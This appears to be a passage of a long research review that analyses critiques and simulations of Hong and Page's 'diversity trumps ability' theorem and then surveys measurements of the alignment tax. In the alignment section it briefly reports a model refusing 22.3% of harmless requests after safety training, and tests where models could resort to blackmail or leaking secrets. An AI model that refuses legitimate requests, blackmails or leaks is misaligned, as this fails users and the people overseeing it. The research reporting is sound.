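All the stated assumptions hold, and φ₁ is the best solver, with an average of 5/2 against 9/4 for each of the others. But if the group starts at b, φ₂ can move to c, φ₃ can move back to b, and they can repeat this forever. No solver can move from b or c to d. The three solvers together do no better than φ₁ alone, so no choice of N and N₁ makes the theorem true.

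Thompson fixes this by requiring that no two solutions have the same value, so any move that doesn't make things worse must make them better. Hong and Page intended to guarantee an improvement, since their verbal summary says that someone "can find an improvement" at every non-optimal solution, but their formal condition was weaker than that summary.

In a response that appears in The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, Page acknowledged that he and Hong had left out the condition, but called ties a "zero probability event" if the values are random. In a 2015 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, he called the counterexample erroneous because it violated a condition in his book, that some solvers can always find a solution of higher value. Romaniega objects that the book instead requires that no solution except the best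 be a "local optimum" for every solver.

Who is right depends on the meaning of "local optimum", which Hong and Page use in two ways. When they introduce their model, it means a solution that a solver cannot improve. By that definition, b is a local optimum for all three of Thompson's solvers, so the counterexample violates the book's condition. In the theorem, the term means a point where a solver's search stops. Because φ₂ moves from b to c, b is not a local optimum for φ₂ under this second definition, and the counterexample is valid.

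Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that a tie-breaking rule would solve the problem. He pointed out that shoppers who are indifferent between one more apple and one more orange still make it to the cashier. Romaniega answers that a tie-breaking rule can choose between b and c, but neither choice leads to d. Suppose we rank c slightly above b. Moving from c to b now makes things worse, so φ₃ can no longer do it, and everyone is stuck at c. The example stops being a counterexample, but only because it no longer satisfies the diversity assumption. Kuehn is right that the theorem is easy to rescue, but the rescue requires the stronger assumption that someone can always make real progress.

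Ties are also sometimes more likely than Page suggests. On a multiple-choice question with four options, all three wrong answers have the same value. The theorem can still hold there if the diversity assumption requires a strict improvement, but then, for each wrong answer, some solver must be able to go straight to the right one. Improving a computer program scored by the number of tests it passes is closer to the gradual search Hong and Page had in mind, though two versions can still tie.

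### Copies of the best solver

Hong and Page introduced their result with a hiring decision. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants, who score between 60% and 90%, and must choose between hiring the 20 highest scorers after the very best one and hiring 20 applicants at random. They wrote that they would give conditions under which the random 20 are the better choice, and that their main result addressed whether less able but diverse people could beat able people "who may themselves be diverse".

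The theorem doesn't address that question, because its group of the best is never diverse. Thompson points out that N and N₁ will generally be much larger than the number of types, so an employer would need to clone the applicants. Suppose each of the 1,000 applicants is a separate type and all are equally likely to be drawn. It would take about 7,500 random draws, on average, to include everyone. A group of the best of the same size would then need about 7.5 million draws, because the best applicant would have to come up 7,500 times. A smaller group might be enough if a few applicants can solve the problem by themselves, as φ₁ and φ₂ do in the four-solution problem. But Romaniega is right that the comparison is effectively between the single best applicant and a group large enough to beat that applicant.

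The result changes if copies are not allowed. In the four-solution example, the three possible pairs of different solvers average 1, 13/16 and 3/4, so a pair chosen at random averages about 0.85. φ₁ is the best individual solver, and φ₂ and φ₃ are tied for second. If searches start slightly more often at b than at a, φ₂ comes second, and the team of the two best solvers always succeeds. If searches start slightly more often at a, φ₃ comes second, and the team of the two best solvers averages about 0.75, which is worse than the random pair. Both cases satisfy Hong and Page's assumptions, so those assumptions don't determine whether a random team beats a team of the best different solvers.

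The assumption that copies add nothing is also unrealistic for people. In Thompson's example, ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, but ten human painters would divide up the work. Hélène Landemore, who uses the theorem to argue for more inclusive democracy, found it amazing that a random group of people who think differently could do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". But Romaniega notes that the model assumes any number of Einsteins can do no more than one.

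Hong and Page call the identical copies an "artifact" of using a finite set of solutions. In their more general version, the best solvers are only similar to one another. Romaniega replies that copies can appear there too, and that the similarity comes from a further assumption that the top solvers are close to the very best one. Page explains the theorem by saying that the best problem solvers tend to think alike. That may well be true of some professions, since graduates of the same few schools might all have learnt the same methods, but someone would have to establish it by studying how people train.

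Hong and Page also assumed that one solver is uniquely best. They wrote that this follows if no two solutions have the same value and all starting points are equally likely. Romaniega's second counterexample shows that it doesn't. Four solutions, a, b, c and d, have values 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One solver can move only from c to d. The other moves from a or b to c but gets stuck there. Both average 0.625, and together they always reach d. No group can outperform these two, so the theorem fails.

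Hong and Page could fairly reply that such an exact tie will almost never happen. But if c rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the second solver becomes uniquely best, with an average of about 0.63. With enough draws, the group of the best now consists only of its copies. The group's average result drops from 1 to 0.63, even though the two solvers are almost exactly as good as before. An employer who wanted two good people would hire both, even if one had scored slightly higher.

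### Is the theorem trivial?

Thompson argues that the corrected theorem has almost no content. It assumes that the best solver sometimes fails and that copies of it add nothing. The other assumptions guarantee that a group with every type of solver never fails. It follows immediately that this group beats any number of copies of the best solver.

Romaniega gives a shorter argument that doesn't need a group of all the solvers. There is a starting point from which the best solver fails, and by the corrected diversity assumption, some other solver can improve on the point where it gets stuck. Adding that second solver never makes the result worse and sometimes makes it better, so the pair does better on average than the best solver alone. The probability theory is needed only to show that a big enough random group will include both members of the pair, and that the other group will fill up with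 copies of the best solver. He observes that one could prove the same thing about drawing balls from a box.

A theorem with an easy proof can still be useful. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity for averaged predictions, which Page also uses and calls the "diversity prediction theorem", takes only a few lines of algebra to prove. That identity holds for any set of numerical predictions, whereas the Hong-Page theorem holds only for solvers that satisfy a long list of conditions. The usefulness of the Hong-Page theorem therefore depends on how often real problem solvers come close to satisfying those conditions.

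Page defends the theorem as a demonstration of what is possible. In his response in The College Fix, he accepts that the conditions are strong, since the random group must always win, but says that one purpose of such a result is to find out whether a random group could ever be better than a group of the best. This is a reasonable purpose, and the answer is yes, so the highest scorers do not always make the best team. The four-solution example confirms this even without copies, since a random pair does better on average than φ₁ and φ₃ when φ₃ is the second-best solver.

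Page also argues that outcomes are often continuous, so the cases in which the random group always wins probably lie inside a much larger set in which it usually wins. This is a conjecture, and his support for it comes from computer simulations that the theorem doesn't cover. It needs separate evidence because a tiny change reversed the result in the example with the values 0.5 and 0.51. In the same response, Page says that one can construct conditions for diversity "to either trump or defeat ability". If so, we can't tell from the theorem which outcome to expect in practice.

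### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

Romaniega constructed such conditions and called the result "ability trumps diversity". He kept the framework of solvers who take turns but compared two specially built groups.

No member of the ability group moves to a worse solution. From some solutions, every member goes straight to the optimum. From each of the others, exactly one member can move to a different solution.

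The diversity group has a wider range of moves. Its members can collectively reach every better solution from all but one of the non-optimal solutions. At that one, a single member makes things worse.

Romaniega also adds a rule for disagreements, which ends the search if one member moves the group to a new solution and another immediately moves it back. Members take turns at random, and everyone has some chance of going next. Under these conditions the ability group always reaches the optimum, so its average result is 1, while the diversity group sometimes stops early and averages less than 1.

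Suppose one member moves the diversity group from a to b and the next moves it back to a. The search ends at a, even though a third member could have moved the group straight to the optimum. The result depends on this stopping rule. Without it, the harmful member could still set the group back, but the others would keep getting turns, and with probability one somebody would eventually reach the optimum. Both groups would then average 1. They would also tie if the rule stayed and the harmful member made an improving move instead, because nobody would undo another member's progress.

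The names of the groups are also somewhat misleading. For every non-optimal solution, someone in the ability group can improve it. This is what Hong and Page's corrected diversity assumption requires, so the group has all the diversity their theorem needs. The difference between the groups is that one has a member who can do harm, under a rule that can make the harm permanent.

Romaniega's theorem shows that a few changes to Hong and Page's assumptions can reverse their conclusion, though he doesn't claim that it describes society. It also draws attention to how much Hong and Page assumed about ability. Even their worst solver recognises the best solution on reaching it and never makes a good one worse. Language models that sometimes lead one another to abandon correct answers would not satisfy that assumption.

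### What the theorem proves

Once the missing condition is added, Hong and Page's proof shows that a large enough random group will beat any number of copies of the best solver, provided that the solvers' abilities complement each other and no solver ever makes a solution worse. They did not prove that a random group beats an equally large group of the best *different* solvers, or that more diversity is better than less. Thompson notes that they didn't define an amount of diversity for the theorem.

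Developers can run the same language model as often as they like, which they couldn't do with a job applicant, but the runs usually aren't the identical copies that Hong and Page's theorem assumes. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so ten runs can produce ten different attempts, and one may succeed where the others got stuck. Hong and Page's identical solvers gain nothing from repetition, so the theorem doesn't show that a model with more varied perspectives would beat a single-value model given as many attempts.

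## In which simulated problems do diverse groups win?

Hong and Page's theorem guarantees a win for the random group only when every member of the rival group is a copy of the same solver. Their paper also describes a computer simulation in which the ten best solvers are all different, which is closer to the hiring decision they began with. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) regard this simulation, rather than the theorem, as the main support for "diversity trumps ability". They replicated its result, then found that fairly small changes to the problem can reverse it.

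### A search on a ring

The simulation has 2,000 points arranged in a ring. Each point is a possible solution, and its height, a random number up to 100, measures how good it is. A solver is an ordered list of three different jump lengths from 1 to 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. A solver checks the point that is its first jump length ahead and moves there if that point is higher. Either way, it then tries its second jump, its third, its first again and so on, until none of the three leads anywhere higher.

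In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) give the example of a solver with the jumps (3, 8, 2) that starts at point 1987. A jump of 3 leads to 1990, which is lower, so the solver stays put. A jump of 8 leads to 1995, which is higher, so it moves there. Its jumps from 1995 lead to 1997, 1998 and, past the end of the ring, 3. These are all lower, so the search ends at 1995, which has a height of 82. A teammate with a jump of 5 could then check 2000, which the first solver can't reach from 1995.

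A solver's score is the average height at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting points. Group members take turns in a fixed order, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find anything higher. All the solvers see the same heights and arrange the solutions in the same order, so they share values and even a representation of the problem, and differ only in their jumps.

In one typical run, Hong and Page's best solver scored 87.3 and their worst 84.3. Choosing ten solvers at random instead of the ten best therefore cost little individual ability (an average score of 85.6 instead of 87.1). As groups, the random ten scored 94.7 and the best ten 93.2. Their averages over 50 trials show the same pattern:

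| Group size and longest jump | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, jumps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, jumps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, jumps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Grim and colleagues tested groups of nine on 1,000 random landscapes. Groups chosen at random scored slightly higher on average than groups of the best individual performers (94.82 versus 92.53), and they were ahead in 97.6% of runs.

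The theorem can't explain this result, because the simulation breaks one of its assumptions. As Thompson points out, the theorem assumes that someone can improve on any solution except the best. With jumps of at most 12, any group that reaches the second-highest point is stuck there unless the highest lies within the next 12 points, which happens less than 1% of the time.

### Randomness or coverage?

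Thompson reproduced the simulation with jumps of up to 20 but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page had measured the diversity of two solvers by counting the positions where their lists differ. One of Thompson's random groups scored 131 out of a possible 135 across its 45 pairs of solvers, and the group of the best solvers scored 120. She reasoned that if diversity caused the random group's success, groups with the maximum score should do even better. She built several, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the random groups benefited from randomness itself, which is known to improve many algorithms, such as those that test whether a number is prime.

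The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). According to Grim and colleagues, who include Singer, he showed that diverse groups are clearly stronger than random ones on some other measures of diversity. They prefer to measure coverage, the share of possible jumps that a group's members hold between them. An earlier version of their paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, explains how they built groups to maximise coverage. They chose the first solver at random, then added solvers who shared no jumps with earlier members until the group had used every jump. These groups beat random groups at every setting in that comparison. Restricting the randomness improved the result, which is the opposite of what Thompson's explanation predicts.

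The two measures can give opposite results. On Hong and Page's measure, (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) are totally different because no position matches, but the two solvers have the same three jumps. In Thompson's version, a group could consist of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2). This group is maximally diverse because its members differ in every position, but it has only ten of the twenty jumps. Ten random solvers have about 16 on average. The group (1, 11, 2), (2, 12, 3) and so on up to (10, 20, 1) is equally diverse on Hong and Page's measure and has all twenty. Thompson's finding may therefore depend on which maximally diverse groups she tried.

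Coverage matters because a group stops only at a point that is higher than every point its jumps can reach. When heights are random, a point that is higher than n others has an average height of

100 − 100/(n + 2),

which is 80 for three jumps and about 93 for twelve. (Actual searches end somewhat higher, because a high stopping point tends to attract searches from more starting points.) The best solvers have poor coverage as a group. On one of Grim and colleagues' landscapes, all nine of the best had both 4 and 12 among their jumps, and the whole group had only five different jumps. Thompson was right that Hong and Page's measure doesn't explain the random group's success, but coverage explains it better than randomness does.

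### Winning by trying everything

The random group's coverage also makes the result less impressive. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that the random group had all twelve possible jumps in nearly half of cases. Such a group can check every position within reach, so it would win even if the best solvers' jumps suited the problem very well.

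This follows from the way Hong and Page draw the groups. A random solver lacks any given jump with probability 9/12, so ten random solvers all lack it with probability 0.75^10, or about 6%. The group has a 46% chance of having all twelve jumps, a 41% chance of lacking exactly one, and a 13% chance of lacking two or more. (Reijula and Kuorikoski incorrectly give 13% as the share of groups that lacked more than two.) The original simulation therefore compares a group that has nearly every jump with a group that has far fewer.

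However, a random group can win without having every method, as long as it covers more of them than the other group. When Hong and Page allowed jumps of up to 20, ten random solvers would almost never have had all twenty jump sizes among them, but their lead over the ten best solvers grew from about 2 points to 2.6.

Reijula and Kuorikoski's other, more serious objection is that on a random landscape, the height of one point gives no information about the height of any other, so a skilled solver has nothing to understand. The best solvers are those whose jumps happen to suit that particular set of random numbers.

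### Problems on which skill carries over

Grim and colleagues tested this by making the landscapes smoother. For a smoothness of 5, they gave random heights only to points about five apart on average, and joined those points with straight slopes. A solver can climb these slopes gradually, as an engineer might keep adjusting a design in the direction that has been working.

They tested for skill by checking whether a solver that did well on one landscape also did well on another of the same smoothness. Someone who is good at judging livestock, for example, should be able to judge more than one herd. At smoothness 0, Hong and Page's original setting, the correlation between solvers' scores on two landscapes was 0.16. It was 0.89 at smoothness 1 and 0.98 at smoothness 4.

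The best solvers on smoother landscapes tended to share particular jumps. At smoothness 1 to 10, at least 97% of the top nine had a jump of 1, which climbs a slope without overshooting the top. From smoothness 5, nearly all of them also had a jump of 12, which gives the best chance of crossing a valley. On the random landscapes, no jump appeared in more than 30% of the top solvers.

The best performers overtook the random groups at a smoothness of about 4, but their lead was small. At smoothness 6, for instance, they averaged 0.760 of the maximum height and the random groups averaged 0.756. A random group usually has the useful jumps too, but it also has less suitable ones. Grim and colleagues suggest that a jump of 2 or 3 can carry a solver over a peak and partway down the other side. In a relay, each solver starts where the last one stopped, so unsuitable jumps can send the whole group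 towards a lower peak.

With Hong and Page's other settings unchanged, diverse groups beat groups with real skill in a narrow range of landscape smoothness. At smoothness 1, 2 and 3, scores on different landscapes were strongly correlated, at 0.89 or more, and random groups still beat groups of the best performers. These figures, from Grim and colleagues, don't quite support their own conclusion that diversity wins only where it is doubtful that the best performers are really experts.

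### What brings the advantage back

Diverse groups regain their advantage on smooth landscapes if there are more methods to choose from. At smoothness 8, groups of the best performers win when jumps go up to 12, but random groups win when jumps go up to 24. Grim and colleagues suggest a rough "rule of three", in which random groups win when the longest jump is at least about three times the smoothness. When more jumps are available, the few jumps that the best solvers share are a smaller fraction of the total, and random solvers duplicate one another less.

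How the members search together also matters. In what Grim and colleagues call a tournament, all members search from the same point, the group moves to the highest point anyone found, and everyone searches again from there. This helps random groups, presumably because an unsuitable method does no harm if somebody else finds a higher point in the same round. Grim and colleagues found that whether members search in turn or at the same time makes a large difference once the landscape and the range of jumps vary. Hong and Page had reported that their own findings did not seem to depend on this choice.

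Holman and colleagues found that in groups of only three, the best solvers beat random ones at the vast majority of settings. Three random solvers have at most nine different jumps between them, and often fewer, so wider coverage is less likely to make up for their weaker methods. But diversity's advantage doesn't keep growing with group size. In Hong and Page's results, doubling the groups from ten to twenty solvers halved the random group's lead, because the twenty best solvers were more varied than the ten best.

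An organisation can also mix experts with randomly chosen people, and a few people with unusual methods can be useful even where expertise matters most. In relays on landscapes smoother than 8, a group of one top performer and eight random solvers beat the group built for maximum coverage. Replacing more random solvers with top performers improved the result until there were seven or eight top performers, and those mixed groups also beat nine top performers. In tournaments, every mixture of top and random solvers beat both unmixed groups, and three or four top performers out of nine worked best.

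### Stairways and other models

Smoothing changes the whole landscape. Reijula and Kuorikoski's earlier paper, *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving* (2021), describes problems built to reward particular skills. They kept the random landscape but added a "stairway", a steadily rising sequence of points that solvers can climb only with the right jumps. One stairway might need jumps of 5 and 12, while a more complex one needs more kinds of jump.

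Here ability and diversity trade off. On stairways that needed three different jumps, groups of the best performers generally won, though their advantage disappeared in groups larger than about ten. They did best in small groups on simple stairways. Random groups had a slight advantage when the group was large and the stairway needed many different jumps. This makes sense because each solver has only three jumps. A solver with the right three can climb a three-jump stairway alone, but a six-jump stairway needs at least two solvers with different jumps, and a group of near-duplicates may not include them.

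Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an older model by Hong and Page, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions and each method reverses a fixed set of them. Each string again had a random value. When the starting point and the order of methods varied, random groups and groups of the best solvers did about equally well. One reason is that using a method twice undoes it, so a solver with four methods can reach at most 16 strings. With 20 decisions, there are more than a million possible strings. So even on random problems, diversity's advantage depends on how the model represents a search.

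A simpler model by Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, avoids groups of near-copies altogether. It has a fixed list of skills, and each person has some probability of making progress with each one. On a hard problem, few of the skills are any use. Suppose there are 20 skills and two teams of two people:

- In the abler team, both people have the same two skills, and each succeeds with probability 0.7 when using one. Together they succeed with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 on either skill.
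- In the more diverse team, each person has two skills that the other lacks, and succeeds with probability 0.5 when using one. The team therefore has four skills at 0.5.

If only one skill, chosen at random, is useful, the abler team succeeds with probability 2 × 0.91/20 = 9.1% and the diverse team with probability 4 × 0.5/20 = 10%. If every skill is useful, the abler team succeeds about 99% of the time and the diverse team about 94%. Diversity matters more on the hard problem because it is difficult to know in advance which skill will help. Similarly, Reijula (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, modeled scientists who learn from one another and found that diversity helped only on sufficiently difficult problems.

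### What a real task would need

A real task resembles the simulations that favour diversity only if the people or programs working on it agree on what counts as a better solution and can recognise one, as programmers can by timing two versions of a program. The theorem has the same requirement.

The best performers must also lack methods that the task needs. One test is to give the same solvers several problems of the same kind. If the same few always came top, and their methods covered everything that worked, a random group would add little. If different solvers came top each time, or if the task needed more methods than any of them had, the case for a varied group would be stronger. That group would have to be large enough to cover more of the useful methods than the best performers do, and have a way to discard bad attempts, such as a tournament.

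Finally, extra attempts have to take little time or computing power. The ring simulation scores a group only on the height where it stops, however many points it checked on the way. A group with twelve different jumps can therefore check more than twice as many points from each position as a group with five, without penalty. If every attempt took an hour of an engineer's time, or computing power that another model could have used for its own attempts, the group with fewer but better methods might win even on a random landscape.

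## Does alignment training make models less capable?

Unlike the solvers in the ring simulation, which never lose a jump, a language model can lose skills, because post-training changes the same weights it uses for everything else. If training a model towards one set of values makes it worse at solving problems, its test scores should fall during that training. Researchers have looked for this drop, called the alignment tax, since 2021 and have often found it, though narrower values may not be the cause.

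### How researchers measure the tax

The usual method is to give a model the same tests before and after alignment training and subtract one score from the other. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the result as

tax = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after),

where θ stands for the model's weights and Φ for its score on a set of general tests. A negative tax means that the training improved the score. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead count any improvement as a tax of zero. The choice matters when someone averages over several models. If one model loses three points and another gains three, the average tax is 0 by the first definition and 1.5 by the second.

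Some researchers also start with a base model, while others start with one that its developer has already post-trained. Starting with a post-trained model lets them measure how much capability the model loses in further alignment training, but not how much it lost in the first round.

Whether alignment training appears to make a model less capable can depend on which tests are averaged. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports how one method of safety training changed four small models' scores on five tests. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, all four gained between 9 and 14 points. On the other tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, gained an average of 0.7 points across all five tests but lost an average of 1.4 when TruthfulQA was excluded. Honesty is a common aim of alignment training,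 so the average without TruthfulQA is a better measure of the effect on other skills.

Differences this small may also be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The early results

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models become less capable when a prompt, rather than alignment training, makes them behave like an assistant. They put a 4,600-word text before each question, with 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, small models did much worse with this text than without it, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test,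 models of all sizes did slightly worse with the text, but changing the layout of the questions affected the scores far more.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the tax better known in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But RLHF lowered scores on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on translation from French, and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

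Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by continuing to train the model on its original pretraining text during RLHF. Scores rose on every affected test. The model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on reading comprehension and translation. Raters liked its answers as much as before. Strengthening the penalty β, which keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, worked less well. It reduced reward substantially, and the reading comprehension scores never fully recovered.

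In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that the effect of RLHF on capability depended on model size. Small models scored much worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored better than before when given no worked examples, and equally well when given a few. RLHF also improved the programming of models already trained on code, presumably because they had become better at following instructions.

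In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the tax throughout training. They started with a version of OpenLLaMA-3B that could already follow instructions, then repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. A before-and-after comparison could therefore have shown either a gain or a loss in common-sense reasoning, depending on when training stopped.

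Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the alignment tax, for example by freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning or averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment training. They have also studied newer kinds of models and training, where the size of the tax still varies widely.

### Recent measurements of preference training

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained two models on a public dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly, without a reward model, to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

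The general score below is the average score on five tests covering knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, programming and mathematics. The alignment score is the share of unseen answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General score | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.86 | 45.25 |
| All the harmlessness data | 71.44 | 53.92 |
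| A random 5% of it | 75.78 | 52.25 |
| A specially selected 5% | 75.93 | 56.07 |

Training on all the harmlessness data lowered the model's capability by 5.4 points. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about four-fifths of the improvement in alignment with a fifth of the capability loss. The selected 5% did better than the random 5%, and made the model more aligned than the full data did. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost only 1.5 points from the full data. The capability lost for a given amount of alignment therefore varies, and a developer who trains on all the available data may lose several times more than necessary.

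### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This makes them better at hard problems, but the training that teaches them to do it can also make them less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) found that the reasoning model s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 60% of a set of dangerous questions, compared with 17% for the ordinary model it was trained from.

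Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They tried two versions of the data. SafeChain, a dataset from an earlier study, includes long reasoning before each refusal, while their own DirectRefusal includes only a short, fixed thought.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
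| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

AIME 2024 and MATH-500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. DirectRefusal made the model very safe, but it then performed worse than the ordinary model without reasoning training. SafeChain lowered performance much less. Its ten-point loss on AIME amounts to three questions out of 30, but scores on both larger tests fell too. The SafeChain paper had reported that the method could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this.

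Sun and colleagues tried to avoid the loss by correcting each training step. Let s be the change in the weights that would most improve safety, and r the change that would most improve reasoning. If they partly oppose each other, so that s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

s − (s·r / |r|²) r,

which removes the part of s that works against reasoning. For example, if s = (3, −2) and r = (0, 1), the corrected step is (3, 0). The guarantee is only approximate, because it ignores effects that grow with the size of the step. The model also practises mathematics, programming and other subjects throughout the training.

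They applied this to three smaller reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The general average rose from 45.94 to 47.39 in the smallest, fell from 65.50 to 64.82 in the middle one, and rose from 73.35 to 73.84 in the largest. Safety scores rose far more, from 44.03 to 92.80 in the middle model. A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, a claim that is hard to maintain given these results. However, the practice problems may have made up for a loss that the safety training caused, so the experiment shows that developers can offset the tax but doesn't show that safety training causes no loss. Some individual scores also changed more than the averages did. For example, the middle model's score on one programming test fell from 39.76 to 33.73.

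Some of the harm from alignment training doesn't show up in general tests. Sun and colleagues found that their model refused 22.3% of harmless requests after training, up from 4.7%, even though they had trained it to answer such requests. Without that part of the training, it refused 47.7%. A model that refuses innocent questions about household chemicals would be less useful to the people asking them, even if its mathematics scores had not changed.

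### Comparisons between models

Alignment training can also start during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. Before post-training, the model trained on these documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the model trained without them. After identical post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout averaged 45% across seven ability tests, compared with 49% for the model trained without them. Models trained on the documents only near the end of pretraining averaged 47%.

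These losses are small and may be partly due to chance, because Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds. They also compared separately trained models rather than one model before and after alignment training.

A broader comparison of finished models provides even less evidence about whether alignment training makes models less capable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models from 12 developers, six of which had enough models to compare within the same company. In those within-company comparisons, knowledge had an average correlation of +0.26 with resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, and −0.14 with good behaviour in invented scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or leak secrets.

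Wang and colleagues warn that these correlations don't establish causation and that each company contributed only a few models. A developer's newer models may also know more and have had more safety training, which would push the correlation up even if the safety training lowered ability. Among the first 21 models, those that knew more tended to behave worse in the invented scenarios (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40 models. The estimates are uncertain enough that this change could be due to chance.

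The most capable public models have all had extensive training on values. According to Tice and colleagues, two common methods at leading labs are constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles, and deliberative alignment, which trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. Models can therefore be highly capable despite such training, but it could still make them less capable than they would otherwise be. If it lowered a model's score by 3 points while practice in mathematics and programming raised the score by 20, the public would see only a 17-point improvement and couldn't compare the model with a version that hadn't been trained on values.

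Developers also have a reason to choose alignment methods that preserve capability. Ouyang and colleagues worried that nobody would adopt a technique that greatly reduced it. If they were right, the methods in use today are the ones that reduce capability only slightly or whose losses other training can offset, so their small effect on capability shows little about alignment training in general.

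### Why scores fall

Post-training can lower a model's scores and, as Sorensen and colleagues' survey comparisons suggested, narrow the values it expresses. The same training could cause both changes, so finding them together doesn't show that narrower values lower the scores. There are also at least four other possible explanations for a lower score.

| Possible cause | What we should see if it is right |
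|---|---|
| Forgetting | Skills that the new training leaves out get worse, and practising them brings them back |
| Refusals scored as errors | Most of the lost points are refusals, on questions that resemble dangerous requests |
| A changed answer format | The loss depends on the layout of the questions or the way the model sets out its reasoning |
| Poor or unsuitable training data | Equal amounts of data with the same aim cause different losses |
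| Narrower values | The loss grows as the range of values shrinks, even if practice, format and data quality stay the same |

Forgetting explains many of the results. Lin and colleagues treat the whole alignment tax as forgetting, and the steady decline in translation during their training fits this. Mixing in pretraining text helps, which also fits, but that text contains many authors' viewpoints as well as examples of translation, so either could explain the benefit. Practice in mathematics and programming is a better test, since it restores skills without restoring political or moral disagreement. When Sun and colleagues left such practice out, one model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on MATH-500, and 30.1 instead of 33.7 on a programming test. The differences are modest, but they are in the direction we would expect from forgetting.

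Refusing questions can lower a model's test score even if the model knows just as much. If a model would answer 80% of the questions on a test correctly but refuses a random 5% of the questions, its score falls to 76%. This probably matters more on tests of chemistry or computer security than on mathematics tests, because few mathematics problems look dangerous.

The format of the training examples may explain much of the damage from DirectRefusal. Both of Huang and colleagues' datasets taught refusal with 1,000 examples, but DirectRefusal also taught the model to think briefly and in a fixed form, which is poorly suited to competition mathematics. Short reasoning may not be the whole problem, though, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. Askell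 and colleagues' assistant text is clearer evidence that format matters. It lowered small models' programming scores without changing any weights, so the models can't have forgotten how to program.

The quality of the data also matters. Kim, Lian and colleagues sorted one collection of preferences into five equal groups, roughly by how strongly the model already favoured one answer in each pair, and trained a separate model on each group. The model trained on the weakest existing preferences lost 0.08 points of general ability, while the one trained on the strongest lost 3.48 points and improved less in alignment. They explain that if a model already strongly prefers the right answer, more training changes its weights without teaching it much, and if it strongly prefers the wrong one, reversing that preference takes large changes. A big difference in length between the two answers also tended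 to increase the loss of ability. All the groups came from the same collection, so differences in the raters' values are unlikely to explain why one loss was more than 40 times the other.

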